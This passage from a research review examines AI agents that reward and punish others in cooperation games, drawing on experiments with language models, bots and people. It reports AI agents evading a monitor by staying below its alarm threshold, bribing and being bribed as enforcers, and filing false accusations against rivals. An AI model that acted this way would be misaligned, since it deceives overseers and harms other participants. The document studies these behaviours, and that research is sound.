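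Zhang and colleagues then trained the same overseer to predict the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure. This reduced the average gap between its choices and the best possible ones from 0.51 to 0.09. In a separate test with 300 new tasks and a different version of the overseer, it handed over 35% of tasks instead of 48%, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%. Making the estimates of failure risk more accurate did not help.

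These overseers did not reward or punish anyone, and the improvement was small on two sets of reasoning problems. But an incentive provider can make the same mistake if it punishes the agents most likely to defect without checking whether punishment will change their behavior. To learn the value of intervening, Zhang and colleagues had to replay the same situation with each possible action, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with people.

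A provider that aims for cooperation can also only count the cooperation it detects, so recipients may learn to look cooperative instead. Alqithami's threat model includes agents that know how the monitor works and misbehave just below the level that would trigger an alarm. If a share x of agents cooperate, the provider records a cooperation level of

x(1 − f) + (1 − x)q.

Suppose 60% of agents cooperate and both error rates are 10%, so the provider records a cooperation level of 58%. If the defectors learn to hide and the provider now records 60% of them as cooperators, the recorded level rises to 78%, although no more agents are cooperating. The smallest effective punishment also rises, from 1.25 to 3.33. If the provider treats the higher recorded level as success and leaves the punishment at 1.25, the remaining cooperators have a reason to defect. If they all defect and hide equally well,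 the provider still records a cooperation level of 60%, compared with 58% at the start.

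## How AI agents respond to rewards and punishments

The evolutionary models assume that players copy whoever earns more. A language-model agent instead reads the rules and history of the game and writes a reply, and its training may already have determined much of what it will do. Agents that learn by trial and error are closer to this assumption, because they shift towards whatever has earned them more.

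In experiments so far, similar sanctions have lowered contributions in some groups of AI agents and accompanied a large rise in contributions in others. They have also led agents to bribe the agent that hands out the fines.

### Punishment without more cooperation

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with agents based on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In one version, agents could punish each other anonymously after every round, spending 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. People had played the same game in earlier laboratory studies.

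The table shows average contributions in the last round. The final column converts the change in contributions into group earnings per player, before subtracting the earnings that punishment destroyed. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total.

| Players | Contribution, no punishment | Contribution, punishment | Change in earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +7.3 |
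| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −1.3 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −1.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.3 |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32. Each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total by 4, so people's gain of 7.3 tokens per player would offset almost two tokens of punishment each. Teo does not report net payoffs, but because the agents had no gain to offset the loss, their total in the last round must have been lower with punishment than without it under these rules.

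Part of the contrast between people and agents comes from how they behaved without punishment. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, which left a lot of cooperation to restore by the end, while the agents' contributions generally stayed flat or rose. But punishment did not raise the largest model's contributions, even though it was giving only 8 of its 20 tokens.

The agents also often punished the wrong players. With the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion-parameter models, players who contributed more received more punishment. With the 7 billion-parameter model, each additional token contributed led to 0.54 more units of punishment. If those units are punishment points, which remove 3 tokens each, an agent lost 1.6 tokens to punishment for each token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 it gave up anyway. These agents contributed less, as an agent following its payoffs would.

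That explanation fits the other models poorly. Agents with 3 billion parameters punished high and low contributors about equally, yet their contributions fell the most. The 32 billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, by 0.25 units for each token they held back. On the same assumption, a contributor would save 0.75 tokens for every 0.6 it gave up, so contributing would leave it better off, but contributions still fell slightly. The pattern of punishment changed considerably when Teo described the sanction in different words, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

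Teo explains this with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a language model recognises the type of game, retrieves the level its training associates with that type, and stays at that level. When told what the others would give, the largest model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each token they added, much like people. It did not use that ability to adjust over repeated rounds. Even when told that a round was the last, it almost always contributed its usual amount, although nobody could punish it in a later round.

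A simpler possibility is that the agents had no reason to avoid losing tokens, because the instructions in the main punishment comparison describe how tokens change hands but never ask the agent to earn as many as possible. The models are also small and old by current standards. Teo's program recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's punishment decision, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

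### Groups that choose their own sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents running on the same model played a 15-round game. At the start of each round, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group where nobody could. Each agent then contributed up to 20 tokens, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them within each group. Every agent received another 20 tokens per round, which it could spend on rewards or punishments or keep.

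Each agent earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes or punishes, and 52 if everybody contributes everything. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so they do not change the total. Without punishment, average earnings would therefore be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution, and any shortfall from that figure is the amount lost to punishment.

| Model | Average contribution | Time in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings without punishment | Actual earnings |
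|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
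| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 43.2 | 39.8 |

The agents that contributed the most did not earn the most. Llama agents gave 5 tokens more per round than GPT-4o agents and earned about 1 token less, though that difference in earnings is well within the variation between runs. GPT-4o-mini agents also contributed slightly more than GPT-4o agents, but earned almost 7 tokens less because they punished far more. With o3-mini at high effort, agents contributed over 60% of their tokens and still earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if everyone had kept everything. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the pattern the theory predicts, in which agents cooperate substantially but are worse off than if they had all defected.

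The Llama agents handed out about 16 rewards for every punishment, but their shortfall of 4.4 tokens still implies just over one punishment token per agent per round. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total, so it has to raise contributions by almost 7 tokens to make up for the loss.

The o1 and o3-mini models, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, free-rode more than the others. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases and those on o1-preview in 51%, while the four non-reasoning models never did. One o1-mini agent explained that without sanctions, giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Game theory assumes that a selfish player makes this calculation, so its assumptions may fit reasoning agents better. But these agents also tended to choose the group without sanctions, where they could not be rewarded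 or punished.

Every model in *Corrupted by Reasoning* rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the earlier experiment it builds on punished 1.66 times for every reward. A preference for rewards protects the agents' welfare, but it may not carry over to other settings. GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished in this experiment, but they often did in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025). There, an agent watched one player refuse to share any of $10 with another, and could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. The agents paid every time unless the researchers gave them invented personal backgrounds. They had no option to reward anyone and always faced blatant selfishness, while the GPT-4o agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* never met a free-rider.

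*Corrupted by Reasoning* doesn't establish how sanctions affected any of these groups, because agents chose which of the two groups to join and every version of the game let at least some agents use sanctions.

### A manager who rewards and punishes

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) let only one agent, the manager, hand out rewards and punishments. Five agents, including the manager, played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, under instructions to maximise their own earnings. The manager saw what everyone contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on rewards and 10 on punishments, with each token adding or removing 3.

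Agents running on Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases when they had no manager and no means of communication, and in every case when they had a manager. With a manager, Qwen Plus agents went from never contributing to contributing in 56–76% of cases. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a manager turns free-riders into cooperators, although Qwen agents still promised contributions they did not make.

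Most of the effect of having managers may come from communication, because the groups with managers could exchange messages and the groups they were compared with could not. In a separate test, agents that could talk but had no manager contributed in 95% of cases for Grok and 62% for Qwen.

A fairer comparison is possible for five of the six models by looking only at groups whose agents could communicate. In the groups with a manager, the agents elected one every five rounds, and holding the post cost 3 tokens per round.

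| Model | Average contribution, no manager | Average contribution, elected manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Grok 3 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Average | 16.5 | 17.0 |

A manager helped GPT-4o groups and seems to have hurt Claude groups, but made almost no difference on average. The additional half token per agent was worth about 1.4 tokens per round to the whole group, less than the 3 tokens the manager's post cost, so the manager slightly lowered total welfare before counting any rewards and punishments. Each average comes from only a few games, and the results are noisy. For example, in two runs of the same set-up, with neither messages nor a manager, Gemini agents contributed in 96% and 55.5% of cases.

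Rewards complicate the welfare calculation because group members receive three tokens for every token the manager spends on rewards. A manager that spends its whole reward budget adds 20 tokens per round to the group's total, even if nobody changes their behaviour. That is a third of what the group would gain from full contribution. Seyedin and colleagues report earnings for groups with different managers but not for groups without one, so their figures cannot be used to separate the tokens added by rewards from the effect of better enforcement.

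The table also shows that Claude agents that could talk already gave 19.9 of their 20 tokens, so no incentive could noticeably increase their giving. Anything a provider spent or destroyed in such a group would be a loss unless its rewards were worth more than they cost.

The threat of punishment may sometimes be enough to sustain cooperation. When Seyedin and colleagues put a manager running on Claude, Grok or GPT-4o in charge of four Qwen agents, the Qwen agents contributed in 91–95% of cases, and the managers handed out no rewards or punishments. The power to punish might have worked without costing anything, as it did for people in the 50-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton. But each pairing played only two games, and the managers also set an example with their own contributions.

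### Bribery and false accusations

An agent that hands out rewards and punishments while also playing the game has its own interests. In the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, paying the manager 5 tokens per round encouraged agents to trade favours for votes. Only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals without the salary, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also did so when it was paid. GPT-4o agents offered none in either case. The agents kept 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Elections did not keep managers in check either. Groups running on a single model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 out of 48.

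In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) measured how bribery affects total payoff. They ran 4,320 games with five agents, all based on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, both reasoning models. Each agent received 10 points per round for 15 rounds and was told to maximise its own earnings. One agent was the leader throughout and could fine the other four. Fining took no points from the leader, but the fined points were removed from the game. Some leaders had no further instructions, some were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and some were told to put the group first whenever the two goals conflicted.

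In some games, agents could also offer each other payments. A leader could accept a payment and still fine the agent that made it, so a bribe did not guarantee protection. In another version, one member was scripted to contribute nothing and offer the leader 1 point every round. Half the games of each type were transparent, meaning all agents could see past contributions, fines, offers to the leader and the leader's responses.

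The table shows average group earnings per round. A group would earn 50 with no contributions or fines. With full contributions and no fines, it would earn 125 on average across the three multipliers (1.5, 2.5 and 3.5).

| Model and leader's goal | Fines only, secret | Fines only, transparent | Payments allowed, secret | Payments allowed, transparent | Scripted briber, secret | Scripted briber, transparent |
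|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, own and group | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

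Allowing payments reduced earnings in every Luna group, by 5.5–8.4% when records were secret and 8.4–20.2% when they were transparent. Luna leaders gave smaller fines to free-riders that offered them money. In the secret games, leaders with no duty to the group fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they made an offer. For leaders told to put the group first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7. After an offer helped them escape a fine, free-riders kept free-riding and paying in 75–83% of cases.

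A bribe is a transfer, so it doesn't directly lower the group's total, and by preventing a fine it saves points that would otherwise disappear. But bribes do damage because the other members learn that a small payment to the leader can replace a much larger contribution to the group. In transparent Luna games with self-interested leaders, allowing payments cut the average member's contribution from 8.1 points to 4.9.

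Haiku agents almost never offered bribes, and most Haiku leaders did not favour those who did. Haiku groups still earned 11.5% less when self-interested leaders could receive payments in secret. Members contributed 16% less, and leaders imposed 26% more in fines. Corruption can't explain the loss, which Baltaji and Varshney attribute to poor calibration, since the leaders punished more than the resulting cooperation was worth.

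Transparency usually lowered earnings once bribery was possible. Luna groups with self-interested leaders earned another 7.3% less. When the group included the scripted briber, transparency cut earnings by 15.2% in those groups and by 12.4% where the leader was also responsible for the group's earnings. Agents could see that someone was free-riding, paying a single point and going unpunished, and average contributions fell by about half. The only clear improvement was a 9.1% rise in earnings among Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first, in games without the scripted briber. When agents couldn't make payments at all, Luna groups earned slightly more with transparency, which suggests that the harm came from showing agents that the leader could be bribed.

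The scripted briber unavoidably reduces earnings somewhat, because it is one of the five agents and contributes nothing. Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much earnings would have fallen if the other four had behaved as before. In Luna groups, the actual losses exceeded this benchmark by 2–9 percentage points in secret games and about 11–17 in transparent ones.

The results also bear on premise 4, which says that the loss requires a provider that aims for cooperation instead of welfare. In the games with fines only and secret records, Luna members contributed less under leaders told to put the group first than under self-interested leaders (5.7 points compared with 7.5), but their groups earned more. Welfare was therefore higher with less cooperation, though the researchers did not test whether the difference in earnings could be due to chance. Haiku groups whose leaders had the same instruction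 contributed and earned the least. Telling a provider to put the group first therefore does not ensure that it will increase the group's welfare.

Agents can also corrupt a sanctioner by misleading it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing companies that share a lake. Agents could report others for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version every report removed its target from the game. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code.

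Those agents broke the rules more often. In the marketing and chatbot games, they also filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although they had not been trained to. Honest agents disappeared almost as quickly as dishonest ones. Punishment can hardly deter defection when it falls on cooperators almost as often as on defectors, according to the earlier formula for mistaken judgements. In the fishing game, the same model's reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing by anyone hurts everyone who uses the lake, so agents gained from reporting real offenders.

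This sensitivity to incentives is closer to the theory than anything in Teo's results, but the models of institutional punishment don't account for it. Defectors in those models can only stop defecting or accept the fine, while Ye and Steinhardt's agents could also turn the punishment on their rivals. Having a small language model check every report improved results in all 12 settings they tested, but required more computation for each report.

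### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement-learning agents start with no ideas about fairness or the type of game and learn only from their rewards. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) uses such agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to compare direct punishment, in which an agent punishes the partner it has just played with, and third-party punishment, in which an uninvolved agent does so.

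Five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But populations that used only direct punishment collected significantly more total reward. So the ranking by cooperation differed from the ranking by welfare, as it does in the peer models of Han, Duong and Perc.

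Punishing a cooperator by mistake lowered the total payoff much more than punishing a defector. The punisher lost 10 and the target lost 3, for a total loss of 13. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 in one version and 12 in another, which reduced the total loss to 6 or 1. The agents also made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random to keep exploring, which alone would lead them to punish about one cooperator in ten. All six combinations that the researchers compared included some form of punishment, so the comparison shows which kind did best but not whether agents would have earned more without any.

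Even agents that do follow rewards have difficulty learning to punish well. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment action to standard independent learners often fails to promote cooperation. A likely reason is that the punisher loses reward immediately, while any benefit arrives only after the other agents have changed their behaviour. The paper proposes guiding agents towards an effective punishment policy instead of waiting for them to discover one. Dasgupta and Musolesi dealt with the same problem by improving the reputation of agents that punished defectors and, in one version, letting them make a net gain from punishing.

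### The comparison that is missing

A direct test of the prediction would run the same AI agents with and without an AI provider, give them the same chances to communicate in both cases, and subtract everything the provider spends from the total payoff. No published experiment seems to have done all three. The table lists which of these features the closest experiments include.

| Experiment | Who sanctions | Comparison without sanctions | Payoffs after sanctions |
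|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Other players | Yes | Not reported |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | Other players | Only for agents that chose it | Yes |
| Seyedin and colleagues | A manager among the players | Yes, for contributions | Only with a manager |
| Baltaji and Varshney | A leader among the players | No | Yes |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Other players | No | Yes |
| Alqithami | An outside monitor | Yes | Yes, without the running cost |

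Alqithami's simulation comes closest, but its agents are simple learners and its monitor works mainly by overriding their actions. The lack of a proper baseline is a serious gap in the research on language-model agents. The leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's games can't be credited with everything their groups earned above 50, because that figure assumes that nobody would contribute without a leader. In the games run by Seyedin and colleagues, most models contributed generously when they could simply talk to each other.

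None of the experiments with language models deducts points from the provider for its computation either. In Baltaji and Varshney's games, a round without a leader would take five decisions, one for each agent. Setting fines requires a sixth, and ruling on payments can require a seventh, so the leader increases the number of model calls by 20–40%. Whether cooperation is worth the extra computation depends on the value of a point, which is not defined in a laboratory game.

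## AI enforcers in groups of people

The effect of an AI agent that rewards or punishes people depends on how they respond. Most research on this simulates people who copy whoever earns more, and adds bots that never change their behaviour. These models show how many bots it takes to change what everyone else does. Real people also care about why someone is punishing them, and in experiments they cooperated less when the punisher stood to profit.

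### Bots that punish defectors

In *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) added punishing bots to a population of simulated humans. The players play a donation game and then have a chance to punish. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a player who defects gains an extra r whatever the partner does, so a smaller r means a weaker temptation to defect. In these units, the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 has r = 1. Punishing takes 0.1 from the punisher and 0.3 from the target. Players either cooperate or defect, and each type can punish the other. The bots always cooperate and punish defectors.

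Players sometimes copy the bots, which never copy anyone, so punishers are less likely to die out through the second-order dilemma.

In a population where everyone meets everyone, with one bot for every two players, punishers took over completely only when r was below 0.3, the size of the fine. Among punishers, a defector earns 1 + r − 0.3, which exceeds a cooperator's 1 when r is above 0.3. For punishers to take over completely, cooperation therefore has to be worth at least 4.3 times what the cooperator gives up.

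The bots made less difference on a grid where each player has four neighbours. Punishers took over without any bots when r was below about 0.17, and filling half the grid with bots raised this limit only to about 0.2. Bots were much more effective in networks where a few players have many connections. At r = 1, filling 10% of the positions with bots was enough if those positions had the most connections, compared with 50% if the positions were chosen at random.

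All these results hold only when players don't respond too strongly to payoffs. When the strength of that response (the selection intensity β) was above about 10, defectors took over despite the bots.

Shen and colleagues report how common each strategy becomes, but not what the players earn. In their game, a punisher who meets a defector adds 1 to the pair's total by cooperating and destroys 0.4 by punishing, so the pair is 0.6 better off than two defectors. Turning defectors into punishers therefore always raises welfare in this game, before subtracting the cost of running the bots. Welfare can fall with the 2001 numbers of Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, where a gift adds 2 to a pair's total and a punishment destroys 3.

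### Bots that lower everyone's payoff

In a related model, cooperation and welfare do conflict (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*). The bots in this model don't play the game themselves. They occupy some of the 10,000 positions on a grid and raise or lower every neighbouring player's payoff by a fixed amount, whether the player cooperates or defects.

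In a population where everyone meets everyone, the bots cannot give cooperators an advantage, because cooperators and defectors gain or lose the same amount. On the grid, cooperators survive in clusters, so defectors have more bots next to them and lose more when those bots lower payoffs. Without bots, 58% of players cooperated at r = 0.05. Filling 10% of the grid with bots that subtract 1 from payoffs was enough to keep cooperation high.

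As the share of bots increased, cooperation stayed high but average payoffs fell. If everyone cooperates, a player earns 1 from each neighbour who plays and loses 1 to each neighbouring bot, so with a share s of bots, the average payoff is 1 − 2s per neighbour. At 10% bots, the average is 0.8, compared with 0.58 when there are no bots and 58% of players cooperate. The advantage disappears at 21% bots, and at 50% the players earn nothing, even though all cooperate.

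Half of this loss arises because each bot replaces a neighbour with whom a player could have cooperated. An AI monitor that runs in the background would replace nobody, so it would avoid this half. The bots are also unusually crude, since they penalise cooperators and defectors alike. When the researchers let bots treat cooperators and defectors differently, cooperation depended on the difference between the bots' effects on the two groups' payoffs. Bots that raised payoffs left players better off than bots that lowered them.

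### Helping everyone or only cooperators

An AI player can also influence people by choosing whom to help. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared AI agents that cooperate with everyone to ones that cooperate only with cooperators. With weak selection, unconditional help led to more cooperation, because simulated people sometimes copied the AI agents. With strong selection, selective help worked better because it rewards cooperation. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024) similarly reports that agents that mimic the players' behaviour promote cooperation.

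However, selective help requires many AI agents. A cooperator gains b − c more than a defector from meeting an AI agent, but c less from meeting a person. The payoff formulas in Booker and colleagues imply that, among N people, cooperators earn more than defectors only if there are more than cN/(b − c) + 1 AI agents. With 100 people and c = 1, that means more than 101 AI agents if b = 2, and more than 26 if b = 5.

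The paper reports only cooperation, but its payoffs also determine welfare. The table below uses 100 people, 150 AI agents, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 10. Amounts are averages per person per meeting and exclude meetings between two AI agents.

| AI agents help | People who cooperate | People's earnings | Minus what the AI agents spend | Plus what the AI agents receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Almost none | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
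| Only cooperators | Almost all | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

People earn more when none of them cooperate, because the AI agents keep giving to them anyway. Which policy gives higher total welfare depends on whether anyone benefits from gifts to the AI agents. If the gifts go to the operator or into a shared budget, selective help gives far higher welfare. If nobody can use the gifts, people give up payoff without benefiting anyone, and welfare is lower with full cooperation than with none.

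### Fair shares and total welfare

Some AI enforcers are meant to increase fairness, which can improve without total welfare rising. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) studied the ultimatum game, which the 2001 paper treated as a special case of punishment. Their model has 100 simulated human proposers, who offer either half or a tenth of a sum, and 100 simulated human receivers, who either accept any offer or reject low ones. They added AI receivers that always reject low offers.

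With weak selection (β = 0.1), a single AI receiver made almost everyone fair. At the strongest selection tested (β = 100), about 58 AI receivers were needed to do the same. AI proposers that always made fair offers had no effect at that strength, because people who accepted low offers still earned more than people who rejected them.

The true threshold is probably higher than 58. If all human receivers accept low offers, a low offer earns 90/(100 + M) on average, where M is the number of AI receivers. This is more than the 0.5 from a fair offer until M reaches 80. Fair offers can prevail with slightly fewer because people copy the AI receivers, which never copy people. An exact solution of the paper's equations gives a threshold of 76. With 57 AI receivers, the chance of fair offers spreading from one proposer to all the others is about 10^−315, so small that a standard computer calculation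 returns zero. With 58, the chance is just large enough for the calculation to return a nonzero value, which may explain the published figure.

Fair offers in this game only change how the sum is divided, and the whole sum is lost whenever a receiver rejects an offer. AI receivers can therefore make the outcome fairer, but they can't raise total welfare above what it was when everyone accepted low offers.

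AI receivers can easily lower total welfare if there are too few of them. Suppose an operator adds 50 AI receivers under strong selection, and people continue to make low offers. A third of the offers go to AI receivers, which reject them, so a third of the money is lost every round without anyone becoming fairer. With enough AI receivers, the rejections stop once all proposers make fair offers. But 58 AI receivers would then collect about 18% of all the money, which helps people only if the operator passes it on.

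Fairness may be worth some loss in total welfare. Total welfare counts every unit equally, but an extra 0.4 may matter more to a receiver who has 0.1 than to a proposer who has 0.9.

Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers that predict what each receiver will accept, and assumed that these predictions are always right. The AI proposers offer 0.5 to receivers who would reject less, and 0.1 to everyone else. About 8 of them were enough at the strongest selection, or 13 by the exact calculation. Nobody rejects their offers, so they don't destroy money directly. But people who learn to demand more will reject low offers from other people until those offers stop. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of AI agents could lower total welfare even when the agents make people fairer.

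### Why paying people to punish backfires

In these models, punishment changes behavior only by changing payoffs. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that people also respond to the punisher's motives. In its main game, one player receives $20 and either keeps it or splits it equally with a second player. A third player can then remove $5 or $10 from the first. In some versions, the third player earns a bonus for doing so.

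In the first experiment, with 950 participants, about 58% shared the money when there was no punisher, 59% when the punisher was unpaid, and only 49% when the punisher was paid. They chose before experiencing any punishment, so the prospect of a paid punisher was enough to reduce sharing.

The second experiment shows that weaker deterrence cannot explain the fall in sharing. Paid punishers penalised 72% of selfish choices and 23% of fair ones, while unpaid punishers penalised 51% and 8%. If these rates apply to the $10 penalty, keeping the money was worth $5.70 more than sharing it when the punisher was unpaid, and $5.10 more when the punisher was paid. Payment therefore made selfishness slightly less profitable, but people still shared less.

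Payment also increased the amount of money destroyed. Given the sharing rates from the first experiment and the punishment rates from the second, a $10 penalty destroys about $4.80 of every $20 with paid punishers and $2.50 with unpaid ones. Sharing only moves money between players, so it does not offset this loss. In a supplementary experiment, Alam and Rai found the same basic effect on cooperation in a public goods game, where contributions do raise the total.

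It is less clear that distrust causes the effect. *Incentivizing Punishment Collapses Cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), a conference abstract covering eight experiments with 4,914 participants, attributed the result partly to people seeing paid punishers as less trustworthy. The published article has nine experiments. In the one that compared trust directly, people trusted paid punishers only slightly less, and the difference could be due to chance. There was a clearer difference in how people saw the game, with 72% thinking its purpose was to maximise earnings when punishers were paid, compared with 53% when they were unpaid.

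Fear of unfair punishment also seems to matter. In another experiment, punishers could penalise only players who had kept everything. This increased sharing overall, especially when the punishers were paid. Consistent punishment was less effective. When the researchers programmed the game to penalise every selfish choice and no fair ones, sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between paid and unpaid punishers did not close.

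When participants in the second player's position could choose a punisher, 42.5% chose a paid one, not foreseeing that this would lower their expected earnings to $4.87, from $5.84 with no punisher.

### Whether people would trust an AI enforcer

People may suspect an AI enforcer's operator of punishing for profit, even if they don't suspect the AI itself, which has no obvious use for a bonus. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* describes experiments in which people did not believe that bots want money, but thought that bots are programmed to behave as if they do. An AI agent whose owner keeps the fines may therefore look much like a paid punisher. *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* reports that people judge punishers who accept payment to have worse character, and they might judge a company that profits from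 its AI agent's fines the same way.

A program may have an advantage in ruling out unfair punishment, because its operator can publish a rule and prevent the program from breaking it. This would resemble the version of Alam and Rai's game in which players who shared were safe from punishment. Such a guarantee is realistic when the program only has to read a recorded contribution. If it has to judge behaviour from text, its mistakes would make the guarantee unreliable, and people who cooperate would again have reason to fear punishment.

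Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, tested how people react to algorithmic punishment in a public goods game. Four players received 200 points each, and anyone who contributed fewer than 200 lost points. These players could choose to be punished by a computer or a human observer. Those who had held back a lot preferred the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. Players rated punishments from both as about equally fair, except that they thought a human who chose the milder of two penalties was fairer than a computer that selected it at random.

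This is some evidence against a general distrust of algorithms, but it doesn't show that an AI enforcer would increase cooperation. Players chose their punisher after contributing, and everyone who held back faced a penalty whichever they chose. People who have broken a rule may also prefer the punisher they expect to be more lenient.

Other studies of attitudes give mixed results. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2025), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked people about hypothetical penalties from an AI system or a human judge. Overall, participants expected the AI penalties to deter more offences, but the difference was significant only for failing to pick up after a dog, not for lighting a fire in a dry area. In *Ruled by Robots*, over 60% of participants preferred to have an algorithm, not a person, decide how to redistribute money, yet they viewed people's decisions more favourably. Support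 for an AI enforcer may therefore not last once it starts handing out penalties.

The models also assume that people copy bots as readily as they copy each other. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played ten rounds of a public goods game with a bot labelled as either a human or an AI. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. But the bot never punished anyone, and players saw only combined results for the group, so they could not tell what the bot did and copy it.

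Other evidence suggests that people treat machines differently from other people. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) found that people in mixed groups expected artificial agents to contribute less than humans. It also cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present.

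An unfair AI agent may weaken enforcement among people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards. If mistaken fines have the same effect, the models leave out some of the harm they do. But the experiments did not include a fair algorithm for comparison, so the effect may have come from dealing with a machine at all, rather than from its unfairness.

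Bots can also increase cooperation among people without fining anyone. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks, some of which included bots that intervened in people's choice of partners. With this intervention, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

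## Incentive schemes that avoid most of the loss

Like the bots that intervened in people's choice of partners, several other schemes can raise cooperation without fines that nobody receives or rewards that lose value when transferred. These schemes are the best reason to doubt that an AI provider must sacrifice total welfare to increase cooperation. All of them still require somebody to find out what the agents did.

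### Promises that nobody has to pay

A promise of payment can change behaviour at no cost if the payment is owed only for outcomes that the promise itself prevents. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a provider that cannot change the rules of a game or fine anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. The k in the title is the amount the provider ends up paying.

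In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server earns 6, and one alone on the slow server earns 4. If they choose the same server, it runs at half speed, so each earns 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The total is 10 if they choose different servers but only 6 if both choose the fast one.

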